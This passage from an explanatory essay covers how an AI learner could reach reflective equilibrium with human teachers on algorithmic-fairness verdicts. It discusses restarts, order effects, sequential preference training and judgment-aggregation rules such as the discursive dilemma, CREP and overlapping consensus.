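| Hiring tool | Fair | Fair | Fair | Unfair |
| Court tool | Fair | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |
| Benefits tool | None | Fair | Unfair | Fair |

In the first run, the learner starts by proposing equal false-alarm rates. The teacher sees that the court tool's rates are 20% in one group and 5% in the other, decides that she approved the tool too quickly, and reverses that verdict. In the second run, the learner starts with equal flag precision, which fits all four of the teacher's verdicts, so she accepts it and changes none of them. In the third run, the learner starts with equal shares, which contradicts three of her verdicts. She refuses to reverse them and drops the principle.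 The learner then proposes equal flag precision, the principle that fits her verdicts best, and she accepts it as she did in the second run.

The three runs produce two endpoints. In both, the exam software and the loan tool are judged unfair and the hiring tool fair, so the learner can report these verdicts as stable. The verdicts on the court tool and the benefits tool differ between the endpoints, so the learner should report them as open. An ordinary run of the formal model, starting from her verdicts alone with weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, would have reached only the precision principle. It would have given that endpoint a perfect score, with no sign that she might also have been content with equal false-alarm rates.

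Running the restarts without her would not have worked either, because with those weights the program would have kept whichever of the three principles it was given first and reversed every verdict that conflicted with it. The restarts would have reached three endpoints, scoring 0.998, 1 and 0.986, which would have agreed only about the exam software. Her refusal to give up three verdicts at once removed one endpoint and made two more verdicts stable.

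### What the number of endpoints can show

Finding one endpoint after a few restarts is weak evidence that there is only one. In the network that Freivogel describes in detail, 1,143 starting points led to 22 endpoints, and a typical endpoint could be reached from 23 of those starting points, or about 2%. Someone choosing starting points at random would need about 150 draws for a 95% chance of finding a particular endpoint of this kind. No teacher will sit through 150 dialogues, so the learner can first use software to search for endpoints, including every branch where options tie. The package described in *Introduction of using the package rethon* already does this. The learner can then use the teacher's time to discuss the few principles whose verdicts differ most.

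The teacher will also remember the earlier runs. If she has just spent an hour defending equal flag precision, she will not consider false-alarm rates with a fresh mind, so the runs should be some time apart. Even then, two runs that reach the same endpoint may show only that she wanted to be consistent with what she said before.

The number of runs that reach an endpoint is weak evidence that the endpoint is right. If five of the eight principles on the list are versions of equal false-alarm rates, most runs may end at equal false-alarm rates because the list contains so many versions of it. *Global Optima and Fixed Points* distinguishes the share of runs that reach a good endpoint from the share of distinct endpoints that are good, and the two can differ widely. The learner should report both figures, along with the list.

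A stable verdict may still be a prejudice. Every run starts from the same recorded verdicts, so a prejudice that none of the listed principles contradicts will remain after every run. To test for this, the learner can also repeat some runs without the verdicts that the teacher gave hesitantly, or with those verdicts reversed. Widening the range of starting points further will not isolate the truth, because it can eliminate every stable verdict. In Freivogel's 30 networks, where the program tried every possible starting point, no sentence was accepted in all the endpoints. The test is useful only for starting points that the teacher, or someone with a claim to be heard, could seriously hold, and the people in charge have to specify those before they see the results.

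## Testing whether the order of cases and teachers changes the endpoint

Two dialogues that begin with the same verdicts and principles can end differently if the learner raises the cases or visits the teachers in a different order. This can happen in three ways. The learner may update its view by a rule that favours whoever spoke last. It may treat settled cases as fixed, so that early verdicts restrict later ones. Or a teacher may answer differently because of a case or conclusion she has just heard.

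### A learner that moves halfway towards each teacher

Suppose the learner keeps a single weight between 0, where only equal flag precision counts, and 1, where only equal false-alarm rates count. The learner starts at 0.5 and visits three teachers, one with a weight of 1 and two with a weight of 0. After each visit, it moves its weight halfway to the teacher's.

| Order of teachers | After one visit | After two | After three |
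|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.19 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.31 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The teachers' views are the same in every row. If the learner judges the court tool by whichever principle has more than half the weight, it calls the tool unfair when the teacher at 1 comes last and fair otherwise.

The order changes the result because each move halves the influence of everything before it. The last teacher counts for 1/2 of the result, the middle one for 1/4, the first for 1/8, and the learner's starting value for the remaining 1/8. A plain average of the three teachers' values is 0.33 in any order. The learner can calculate it as it goes by moving all the way to the first teacher's value, halfway to the second's and a third of the way to the third's.

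Visiting the same teachers again doesn't reduce the effect of order if the learner still moves halfway each time. After many rounds, it finishes each round at 0.14 in the order 1, 0, 0 and at 0.57 in the order 0, 0, 1, a wider gap than after one round. Moving a tenth of the way each time changes those figures to 0.30 and 0.37, but the starting value then influences the result for about ten rounds.

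A plain average has a drawback too, because it gives the last teacher no extra weight if she knows something the others didn't, such as a change in how the police record arrests. The learner should take any such fact back to the earlier teachers and ask them again.

### What happens when language models learn preferences in sequence

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train on one set of human preferences after another. In a common method, direct preference optimisation, each training example is a pair of answers, and training makes the model favour the one people preferred. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, prove that for this family of methods the order of the sets makes no difference if every stage reaches its exact optimum. The final model then satisfies

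log π(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + f₁(x, y) + … + fₙ(x, y) + c(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the final model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the corresponding probability for the original model. Each f is the contribution of one set of preferences, and c(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each f depends only on its own set, not on what the model had learned before, so the sum of the f's is the same in any order. Order does matter under the halfway rule, because the size of each move depends on the learner's current position.

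But if ten sets of data each reflect the same mild preference, summing them would produce a strong preference, whereas averaging them would keep it mild, as the teachers asked.

Real training also stops short of the exact optimum. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on pairs of objectives in both orders. The table gives the final accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model had moved towards the preferred answer. An unchanged model would score 50%.

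| Objective | Trained together with | Accuracy if taught first | Accuracy if taught second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| Verbosity | Coherence | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| Coherence | Verbosity | 57.0% | 59.8% |

Three of the four objectives scored higher when they were trained second, but only by 2 to 4 points. Training on a second objective at all mattered more than the order. Helpfulness reached 66.1% when the model trained on it alone, and fell well short of that in both orders. In another dataset, where the safety signal was much stronger, the model trained on harmlessness first and kept its 96% harmlessness accuracy throughout the helpfulness training that followed.

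Bhandari and colleagues also found that the second stage mostly did not oppose the first directly. Its updates were nearly at right angles to the earlier objective, although they call this evidence only suggestive. If the same holds for a learner trained on teachers' answers, a later teacher could weaken an earlier teacher's lessons without contradicting them. The learner would then have to retest old lessons even where it has recorded no conflict.

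### When early verdicts bind later ones

An update rule that ignores order does not guarantee the same endpoint if the learner never revisits settled cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built this restriction into their simulation of people who reflect separately and then compare results.

In the model, a case is a string of five yes-or-no answers about its features, which makes 32 possible cases. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features in which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. For example, a principle with a tolerance of 0.2 covers its central case and the five cases that differ from it in one feature. There are 128 possible endpoints, excluding principles that accept everything or nothing. Two agents choosing endpoints at random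 would agree less than 1% of the time.

Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. The agent takes the cases one at a time and lets its principle decide unless an intuition disagrees. It then responds in one of four ways, much like the options open to a teacher, and each kind of agent has a favourite:

- A rule-changer moves the central case.
- A tolerance-changer widens or narrows the tolerance.
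- A peeler drops the intuition.
- A postponer sets the case aside, and later lets the principle decide it without the intuition.

An agent follows its favourite response at least 90% of the time. The reported simulations cover rule-changers, tolerance-changers and agents that pick a response at random.

The agent never reopens a settled case, whatever the response. Any new principle must fit every case the agent has already sorted. If no permitted change produces such a principle, the agent gives up the intuition.

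A smaller example shows how this makes the order matter. Suppose cases differ only in whether they have equal false-alarm rates, equal flag precision and a right of appeal. A rule-changer starts with the central case YYY, which has all three features, and tolerates one difference, so it counts a tool as fair if it has at least two of them. It has no intuition about a housing tool with equal rates and precision but no appeal (YYN), but it has an intuition that a visa tool with only a right of appeal (NNY) is fair.

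If the housing tool comes first, the principle accepts it, but then conflicts with the agent's intuition that the visa tool is fair. The two tools differ in all three features, so no central case is within one difference of both, and the agent drops its intuition and calls the visa tool unfair. If the visa tool comes first, the agent moves its central case to NYY or YNY to accept it. The housing tool is now two differences away, so the agent calls it unfair. Both verdicts switch with the order, and when the housing tool comes first, the agent loses its only intuition because of a case about which it had no opinion.

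### How ten agents drift apart

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the full model with ten agents at a time and counted the different endpoints. When the agents started with different principles, they reached close to ten different endpoints on average, so almost none of them agreed. Starting with the same principle greatly reduced that number, but the agents could still diverge. They diverged more when more of the cases came with intuitions, because each intuition can create a conflict that two agents may resolve differently.

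Rule-changers end up further apart than tolerance-changers because there are more ways to move a central case than to adjust a tolerance. But agreement among tolerance-changers is sometimes useless, because after a run of cases that seem unacceptable, an agent with a low tolerance may narrow it until the principle accepts nothing.

In some runs, agents had an intuition to accept a case only if it had one particular feature. This pattern reduced the number of endpoints only when about a tenth of the cases or fewer came with intuitions.

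The agents did well when they shared all of the following:

- the starting principle
- the way of responding to conflicts
- a ranking of which features matter most
- the proportion of cases with intuitions
- the order of cases

Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to match in all these ways and also have the same intuitions. Even agents with the same starting principle, intuitions and order of cases could still disagree in the end, because a little randomness in how they responded to conflicts was enough to separate them. Sharing a starting principle did more to keep agents' final principles similar than sharing an order of cases, so a team with time for only one kind of test should probably vary the starting principle.

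The ban on reopening cases guarantees that every agent finishes, whereas an agent free to reconsider might go back and forth forever. Baumgaertner and Lassiter describe such simplifications as favourable to the method and infer that real people would do no better. That inference is sound about whether one person reaches an equilibrium, but much weaker about whether several people reach the same one. In the example of the two tools, an agent that could reopen the housing case would end up accepting the visa tool in either order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say in their conclusion that guaranteeing an endpoint for each agent may hinder agreement between agents. The number of endpoints may therefore overstate how much real teachers would end up disagreeing if they could change their minds about old cases.

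### Teachers who react to what they have just heard

Order can also sway real teachers in ways that neither an update rule nor a closed case explains. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In the Switch case, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the Push case, someone pushes a hiker into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

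Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Push moved much less, from 5.5 when first to 5.2 when second. As a result, 24% of participants gave the two cases the same rating if they saw Switch first, compared with 45% if they saw Push first. Neither expertise nor reflection reduced the shift, although participants told to reflect took about twice as long to answer. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later research has confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments.

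The evidence about principles is less consistent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order also affected which principles philosophers later endorsed. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. In the later study the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect disappeared. However, only 66 of the later philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper comparison.

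The difference between Switch and Push may be the most useful result for a teaching dialogue. People's less firm verdicts tend to move towards firmer ones they gave earlier. If a teacher is sure that the exam software is unfair but unsure about the court tool, asking about the exam software first may make her more likely to judge the court tool unfair too. However, the boxcar cases concern killing, so the effect could be larger or smaller for cases about false-alarm rates.

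Some of the shift could be learning rather than bias, since the first case may draw attention to something relevant in the second. But everyone has seen both cases by the end, so if the lesson is good, people who saw them in the other order should accept it too when they get a chance to revise.

Hearing other teachers' conclusions can have a stronger effect. Suppose four of ten teachers firmly favour equal false-alarm rates, three firmly favour equal flag precision, and three are unsure and will follow the first conclusion they hear. Equal false-alarm rates win seven to three if one of the four speaks first, but equal precision wins six to four if one of its three firm supporters does. Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect that agents who shared their conclusions would agree much more often, and compare this to courts following earlier rulings. They are probably right, but this kind of agreement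 reflects who spoke first more than what the teachers think.

If the learner is a language model, it may add order effects of its own. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models assign blame differently depending on, among other things, whether they give their verdict or their explanation first. This instability is concentrated in borderline cases, the ones a learner most needs to discuss. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents each pair of situations in both orders because models tend to favour an answer for its position. It leaves open whether such effects are larger in models than in people. A learner comparing two principles should also consider them in both orders, and discard any preference that changes with the order.

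### Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

The learner can begin by replaying the teachers' recorded answers in different orders, which takes none of the teachers' time. It should run some orders twice to see how much of the variation comes from random choices, such as the one between NYY and YNY. It can then repeat the test with settled cases open to revision. If this removes some of the variation, that part came from closing cases too early. Any remaining variation that chance doesn't explain points to the update rule. Only live dialogues can show how the teachers would have answered in a different order.

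Fifteen sets of preferences have more than a trillion possible orders, too many to try. *STAGE* (2026), which concerns training on many preferences, compares a sequence of 15 stages from easy to hard with one from hard to easy. Reversing the order takes only one extra run, but it can miss large differences. With the halfway rule, teachers in the order 0, 1, 0 give an endpoint of 0.31 both forwards and backwards, while other orders of the same teachers give 0.19 and 0.56. Random orders are safer. If one order in ten leads to a different endpoint, 29 random replays have a 95% chance of including at least one such order.

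Random orders also prevent anyone from choosing a sequence that favours a particular principle. But the endpoint of a single random order still depends on that order, and the halfway learner has a one-in-three chance of ending at 0.56 and calling the court tool unfair. Shuffling can also separate cases that belong together, such as the two versions of the scenario about unequal gains that helped an educator see why competition mattered to her. The learner can keep such pairs together and shuffle the pairs, reversing the order within some of them.

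Reopening old cases keeps early verdicts from binding later ones, but it takes more of the teacher's time, and she may keep returning to the same questions without settling them. The learner can limit both problems by reopening only cases that a new principle would decide differently, starting with those that an earlier principle settled without any intuition from her. It should also ask about the first few cases again at the end, when she has seen all the cases.

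Running the dialogues in parallel, so that no teacher hears another's conclusions, protects against the influence of whoever speaks first, but teachers then miss good arguments that would have changed their minds. The learner could pass on the arguments without saying who made them or how many people agreed, though a forceful argument may still reveal which side is winning. Somebody must also combine the separate results, and order can matter again if the group votes on one question at a time and treats each result as binding on later votes.

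The learner can also report the spread of endpoints, but this is a poor substitute for fixing a faulty update rule. The range of 0.19 to 0.56 comes from the halfway rule and doesn't reflect disagreement or doubt among the three teachers, whose answers never changed. A spread from live dialogues is more informative. If a teacher calls the court tool fair after one sequence of cases and unfair after another, the learner should record her verdict as unsettled, show her both answers and the cases that preceded them, and ask which she stands by. If she doesn't know, the court will have to act without her verdict.

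## Reaching a separate equilibrium with each teacher and combining the results

The learner can question each teacher in private, bring her to a separate equilibrium, and combine the equilibria only after all the dialogues end. If two teachers reach the same principle, neither copied it from the other, though the learner may have suggested it to both. The stored equilibria also show who disagreed and about what, so the people in charge can recombine them differently without questioning anyone again. But somebody has to choose the rule for combining them, and reasonable rules give different results.

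### Three consistent teachers and a contradictory majority

Suppose three teachers, Amara, Ben and Carla, have each finished a dialogue about the court tool. Amara thinks wrongful flags (false alarms) are the error that matters most. Since the rate of wrongful flags differs between the groups, she concludes the tool is unfair. Ben agrees that wrongful flags matter most, but he believes judges treat a flag only as a reason to read the file more closely, so he finds the tool fair. Carla cares most about flag precision, which is equal between the groups, so she also finds the tool fair. She grants that it would be unfair if wrongful flags mattered most.

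| | Wrongful flags matter most | If so, the tool is unfair | The tool is unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers contradict each other, even though each teacher's own answers are consistent. A learner that adopted all three majority answers would hold a principle, accept that it implies a particular conclusion about the court tool, and deny that conclusion.

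Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma and show how general it is. In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each reason has two supporters, but every employee rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. If the group votes on the reasons and follows the result, it will make a sacrifice that none of its members wants.

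### Why no rule has every desirable property

List and Pettit then asked whether a better rule than majority voting could avoid the dilemma. They assume that each person's judgments have three properties:

- They are complete, so for every statement under discussion she accepts either the statement or its negation.
- They are consistent, so she never accepts both.
- They are deductively closed, so she accepts whatever follows from her other judgments.

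The group's judgments should have the same properties, and the rule that produces them should meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of such people.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if people swap their sets of judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

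List and Pettit prove that no rule can do all this for a group of two or more people if the statements include two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and its negation. They add that other logical connections, such as "if", give similar results.

Two of the three teachers accept that wrongful flags matter most, two accept the if-then statement, and two hold that the tool is fair. Under anonymity and systematicity, statements with the same number of supporters must get the same answer, so the group has to accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their negations. But in the logic that List and Pettit use, denying the if-then statement means holding, as Ben does, that wrongful flags matter most and the tool is still fair. The group would have denied both of those claims, so it would contradict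 itself in this case too.

### What each way out gives up

Each of the following rules avoids the contradiction by giving up at least one of these requirements.

| Rule | What it gives up | Result for the three teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the reasons and derive the verdict | Systematicity | Unfair |
| Vote on the verdict alone | Systematicity and completeness | Fair, with no agreed reason |
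| Settle one question at a time | Systematicity | Depends on the order |
| Let one person decide | Anonymity | That person's view |
| Accept only what more than two thirds support | Completeness | No answer to any question |
| Use the rule only for groups whose views line up | Universal domain | These teachers do not qualify |

Voting on the reasons suits a learner because the learner needs principles it can apply to tools the teachers have never seen. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026), named after an online forum where users judge each other's conduct, similarly proposes that moral data in general be combined by aggregating the justifications people give instead of relying on the number of votes for each label. But with these teachers, giving priority to reasons would lead the learner to judge a tool unfair even though two of them consider it fair.

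Voting on reasons also conflicts with the method the teachers have just used, because it leaves no way for a firm verdict to overturn a principle. List and Pettit make the related point that people disagree about which statements are the premises. Carla might be surer that the court tool is fair than of anything she believes about errors in general. Voting only on the verdict would take account of that, but the learner could not infer from it whether the next tool is fair.

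The supermajority rule works for any number of questions, k, if the group accepts only statements that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each accepted statement, so at least one member accepts all of them. Since her views are consistent, the accepted statements are too. With 30 teachers, each answer needs at least 21 supporters if there are three questions and 28 if there are ten. A dialogue about fairness will raise many more than ten questions, so in practice the rule requires near unanimity.

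The last row of the table describes groups that can stand in a line so that, on every question, all who say yes are on one side of all who say no. In a group with an odd number of members, the person in the middle then agrees with every majority, so the majority answers are as consistent as that person's. Amara, Ben and Carla cannot line up like this, because each is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end of the line, and there are only two ends. The learner can test for such a line as soon as it has each teacher's endpoint, and can safely use majority voting if it finds one.

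If one person decides, her power can be limited. List and Pettit suggest letting that person act only when the majority answers conflict with one another, and allowing her decisions to be appealed.

### When the order of questions decides the result

Groups often settle one question at a time and treat earlier answers as binding. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2004) studies such groups. They vote on each new question unless earlier answers already imply the result, in which case they accept the implication even if a majority disagrees. For the court tool, the group decides the first two questions by majority vote, and those answers imply the answer to the last.

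| Last question | Answer forced on the group | Whose position it ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool unfair? | Yes | Amara's |
| If wrongful flags matter most, is the tool unfair? | No | Ben's |
| Do wrongful flags matter most? | No | Carla's |

The three questions have six possible orders. The tool is judged unfair in two of them and fair in four, and each teacher's complete position wins in two.

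List's 2002 working paper on the same model gives a more striking example. All three members of a government oppose higher taxes, but two of the three want to spend more on education, two on health and two on defence. All agree that they can afford only two of the increases without raising taxes. If the government decides on taxes first, it rules out a rise, increases two budgets and refuses the third. If it decides on taxes last, it has already committed itself to all three increases and must raise taxes against the wishes of every member.

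List proves that taking questions in different orders can lead to opposite answers on some question if and only if the group's initial answers are jointly inconsistent. The learner can therefore check for this inconsistency before choosing an order. List also proves that no rule can always prevent dependence on order if it gives all members equal weight, accepts any consistent views and answers every question.

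When the result depends on the order of the questions, whoever sets the order has power over the result, and that would often be the learner. A teacher can also gain by lying. Suppose Ben cares more about the verdict than about the reasons, and the question about the tool comes last. If he falsely gives the same answers as Carla, a majority denies that wrongful flags matter most, nothing then forces the group to call the tool unfair, and the vote goes his way. Drawing the order by lot would not discourage him, because his false answers lead to a verdict of fair in every order. List shows that, with majority voting, nobody can gain by giving false answers when the honest answers lead to the same result in every order.

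### Averages, common ground and the nearest endpoint

The learner could average the weights that teachers give to principles instead of taking votes on statements. Suppose each teacher divides a total weight of 1 between equal false-alarm rates and equal flag precision. Amara gives equal false-alarm rates 0.9, Ben 0.7 and Carla 0.1, for an average of 0.57. The learner also has to know how much weight on equal false-alarm rates makes the court tool unfair. Amara and Carla say anything above 0.5, while Ben says anything above 0.8, for an average threshold of 0.6. The average weight is just below that threshold, so the learner concludes that the tool is fair.

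If Carla had given false alarms a weight of 0.3, the average would have been 0.63 and the tool would have counted as unfair, although she would still have considered it fair. Averaging always produces an answer, but the answer can depend on a weight that a teacher could not defend to one decimal place. Averaging also gives Carla a reason to exaggerate.

Averaging can even reverse a unanimous preference. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods for aggregating moral evaluations violates the weak Pareto principle that a group should prefer one option to another if all its members do. It interprets the result as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. In an invented example, Amara rates tool X at 9 out of 10 in each of two cases and tool Y at 8 in each of eight cases. Carla rates X at 3 in each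 of eight cases and Y at 2 in each of two. Both prefer X, but if the learner pools all the ratings, X averages 4.2 and Y averages 6.8. The learner avoids this reversal if it averages each teacher's ratings first and then averages the two results, which gives X a score of 6 and Y a score of 5.

Much AI training already combines people's judgments without anyone choosing how. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), training a model on people's comparisons of its answers often unintentionally implements the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Developers who don't realize this are unlikely to have considered whether the Borda count is a good way to combine those judgments.

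A more cautious learner would keep only what all the teachers accept. The result is always consistent, but Amara, Ben and Carla agree on none of the three statements. Separate reflection may create some common ground, though in Freivogel's simulations the share of compatible pairs rose only from 7% to 31%. The rule is most useful for prohibitions. If all three teachers reject flagging 120 more people in group B to equalise the rates, the learner can record that the court should not do it. On everything else the court would carry on as before, which favours those who like the current tool.

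The learner could also choose the endpoint that differs from the others on the fewest statements in total. The table adds up each teacher's disagreements with the other two.

| Endpoint | All statements count equally | The verdict counts double | Each of the two reasons counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara's | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben's | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Carla's | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The winning endpoint is always consistent, because some teacher holds it. But if all statements count equally, the three endpoints tie. Counting the verdict double breaks the tie in favor of judging the tool fair, while counting the reasons double favors judging it unfair. Choosing the weights therefore means choosing again between voting on verdicts and voting on reasons.

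### Keeping several endpoints

The learner could keep all three endpoints instead of producing a single answer, and choose among them according to the context. For instance, it could use Amara's where a flag leads to detention and Ben's where a judge only reads the file. This works when the endpoints differ because the teachers had different uses in mind. It fails if Amara also objects to the tool where a judge only reads the file.

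Another option is to let each user choose. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes recent work in which different stakeholders set their own targets for an AI, which removes the need to combine them. This may suit a personal assistant, but the court tool's users are judges, and the people it flags have no choice. Two defendants with the same record could be treated differently because their judges preferred different endpoints. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about who should receive donated kidneys, found that people decide in such different ways that their preferences are hard to combine. It still considers a combined policy desirable, because a policy of this kind should apply uniformly.

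A vote between whole endpoints would at least give everyone the same rule, but these three would tie because each has one supporter. Drawing one at random would make the tool fair with probability two thirds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that methods such as equal weighting, consensus, random choice and user choice express different moral priorities and should not be treated as technical details. If the people in charge exclude some views as unacceptable, the paper recommends that they report what they excluded, who decided, and whether the exclusion falls more heavily on some populations.

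A learner with many teachers might adopt a list of principles drawn from their suggestions. The AI company Anthropic tried this in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a thousand people contributed through Polis, an online deliberation platform, and the researchers reduced their suggestions to 75 principles. About half of this public list overlapped with the company's own. A model trained on the public list performed as well as one trained on the company's, and was less biased.

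*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that this process offers no formal guarantees, and suggests borrowing from multi-winner voting, the theory of electing committees. Suppose six of ten teachers support three slightly different versions of equal false-alarm rates, and four support equal flag precision. If the learner takes the three most popular principles, it gets three versions of the same idea and nothing from the minority. A proportional rule would reserve a place for equal flag precision, but someone would still have to decide what happens when the selected principles conflict.

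*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports the same problem in the search for lists of principles that reproduce people's recorded preferences. Scoring principles separately tended to select near-duplicates. Choosing principles for how well they worked together gave more varied lists that reproduced the preferences about as accurately. So a list may match the teachers' verdicts well and still leave out principles that some of them hold.

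### Testing public attitudes against moral theories

All these rules combine the teachers' views only with each other. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, bring in moral theories as well. CREP is a procedure for making policy in four steps:

1. Researchers collect public judgments through surveys and, where possible, citizens' juries.
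2. They screen out judgments that reflect prejudice or depend on mood, wording or the order of questions.
3. Policymakers and experts compare the remaining judgments with the main moral theories. A judgment gains weight with each theory that supports it.
4. They propose a policy, which then goes through the normal democratic process.

Savulescu and colleagues apply CREP to the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected more than 40 million data points about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Participants preferred to save women over men, but sex is not a reason under utilitarian, Kantian or contractualist theories, so CREP disregards that preference. Participants also preferred to save more lives. Utilitarianism supports this, and so does contractualism, which here means choosing as if you did not know who you would be in the crash. There is therefore a strong case for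 letting this preference shape policy. Preferences about age and disability need more deliberation.

Savulescu and colleagues also explain why they would not let each owner program her own car. In earlier research, 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. But median willingness to buy, on a scale from 1 to 100, was only 19 for a car that would sacrifice its owner, compared with 50 for one that would protect her and her family.

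Other researchers have taken up the procedure. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* describes a study that used it to survey experts and British citizens about trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compare the procedure with referendums, which they say often miss the reasoning behind people's preferences. A job announcement reposted by Bauer (2026) describes a national research programme in Singapore based on collective reflective equilibrium, whose topics include AI.

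Despite its name, CREP differs from reflective equilibrium in an important way. It uses the theories to judge the public's intuitions but does not revise the theories in response. Savulescu and colleagues intend this because they want a policy, not a settled moral theory, but it makes the policy depend heavily on who picks the theories. Savulescu and colleagues prefer theories that philosophers take seriously over popular ones, though they accept that theories too far from public opinion would make the policy less legitimate.

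The screening step also requires moral judgment. People in one study always saved a non-disabled patient before a disabled one, even when the disability was mild. Someone who thinks disability is a mere difference will remove this preference as prejudice, while someone who thinks some disabilities make life worse may keep part of it. For the court tool, the screeners would have to decide whether a teacher's distrust of arrest figures is a bias or an insight. If they discard her view, they also lose the record of disagreement that separate dialogues provide.

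CREP helps least when the theories disagree. Savulescu and colleagues say they have no ready method for handling a common intuition that only some theories support. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* also concedes that it is unclear how to decide whether a theory or an intuition should change.

For the court, CREP could probably rule out equalising the rates by flagging 120 more people in group B. A contractualist who does not know which of the 2,000 defendants she will be has a 7% chance of being wrongly flagged by the current tool (140 of 2,000). The change would raise her chance to 13% without catching anyone else, so both she and a utilitarian would reject it. But this does not show that the current tool is fair, so it does not help resolve Amara's disagreement with Ben and Carla.

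*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) objects to aggregation more generally, because deliberation can bring up considerations that change how people see a case. Suppose Carla knows that judges in this court detain nearly everyone the tool flags, while Ben reached his verdict believing that they only read the file more closely. If Carla told him, he might well join Amara. The majority answers would then be consistent, and they would count the tool as unfair. If the learner questions Ben and Carla separately and only combines their answers, Ben may never find out what Carla knows.

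## Bringing all teachers to one joint equilibrium

In a joint procedure, the teachers explain their reasons to each other and revise their principles and verdicts in response, until they all accept the same set. Carla would tell Ben how judges use the tool, and nobody would need a rule for combining the results. However, the teachers may never agree, or they may agree because of social pressure rather than a good argument.

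### Accepting one principle for different reasons

Rawls took up a similar problem in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought that people in a free society would always hold incompatible moral and religious outlooks, many of them reasonable, and he now counted his own 1971 theory among them. Lohse (2024) explains in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* that Rawls's solution was a political conception of justice, a set of principles for society's basic institutions that presupposes no particular outlook. If each citizen can justify the same conception from within her own outlook, there is an overlapping consensus. This is more stable than a compromise between rival interests, which may collapse when one side grows stronger.

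Rawls also described this state in terms of reflective equilibrium. He calls an equilibrium general if the citizens all accept the same political conception, and full if it is also wide, which here means that each has carefully considered the others' views and arguments. (The full equilibrium in Beisbart and colleagues' model is something different, a perfect fit between one person's theory and her commitments.)

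Amara, Ben and Carla might all accept the further principle that no judge may detain someone because of a flag alone. Amara could accept it because it protects wrongly flagged people from the worst harm, Ben because he thinks a flag should only make judges read the file, and Carla because even a flag with 80% precision is wrong one time in five. They would still disagree about whether the tool is fair, but the learner would have a principle it could use. A joint equilibrium needs to cover only what the learner will apply, not all of the teachers' moral beliefs.

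Rawls suggested that people may come to value principles of justice because they see them work, and may later adjust their outlooks if they notice a conflict. He did not try to show that an overlapping consensus would form. He also assumed that every outlook in a justified consensus must support the shared conception, not merely be compatible with it.

### Lohse's simulated citizens

Lohse tests this assumption with a version of Beisbart and colleagues' model that adds, drops or reverses one sentence at a time. His pool has 17 sentences, so the model compares only 34 sets of commitments at each revision, instead of about 129 million. The theory starts empty and also changes one sentence at a time. Lohse prefers this version because Rawls's solution would be of little use if only a supercomputer could reach it.

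The 17 sentences are four moral outlooks, 12 everyday moral judgments and one political conception. For each pair of outlook and everyday judgment, the program randomly sets whether the outlook implies the judgment, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. Each simulated citizen starts with random views on the everyday judgments and none on the outlooks or the conception. To represent wide equilibrium, Lohse has all citizens of a society consider the same sentences and arguments. He varied how the four outlooks relate to the conception, which gave 70 arrangements, and ran 1,000 simulations of each.

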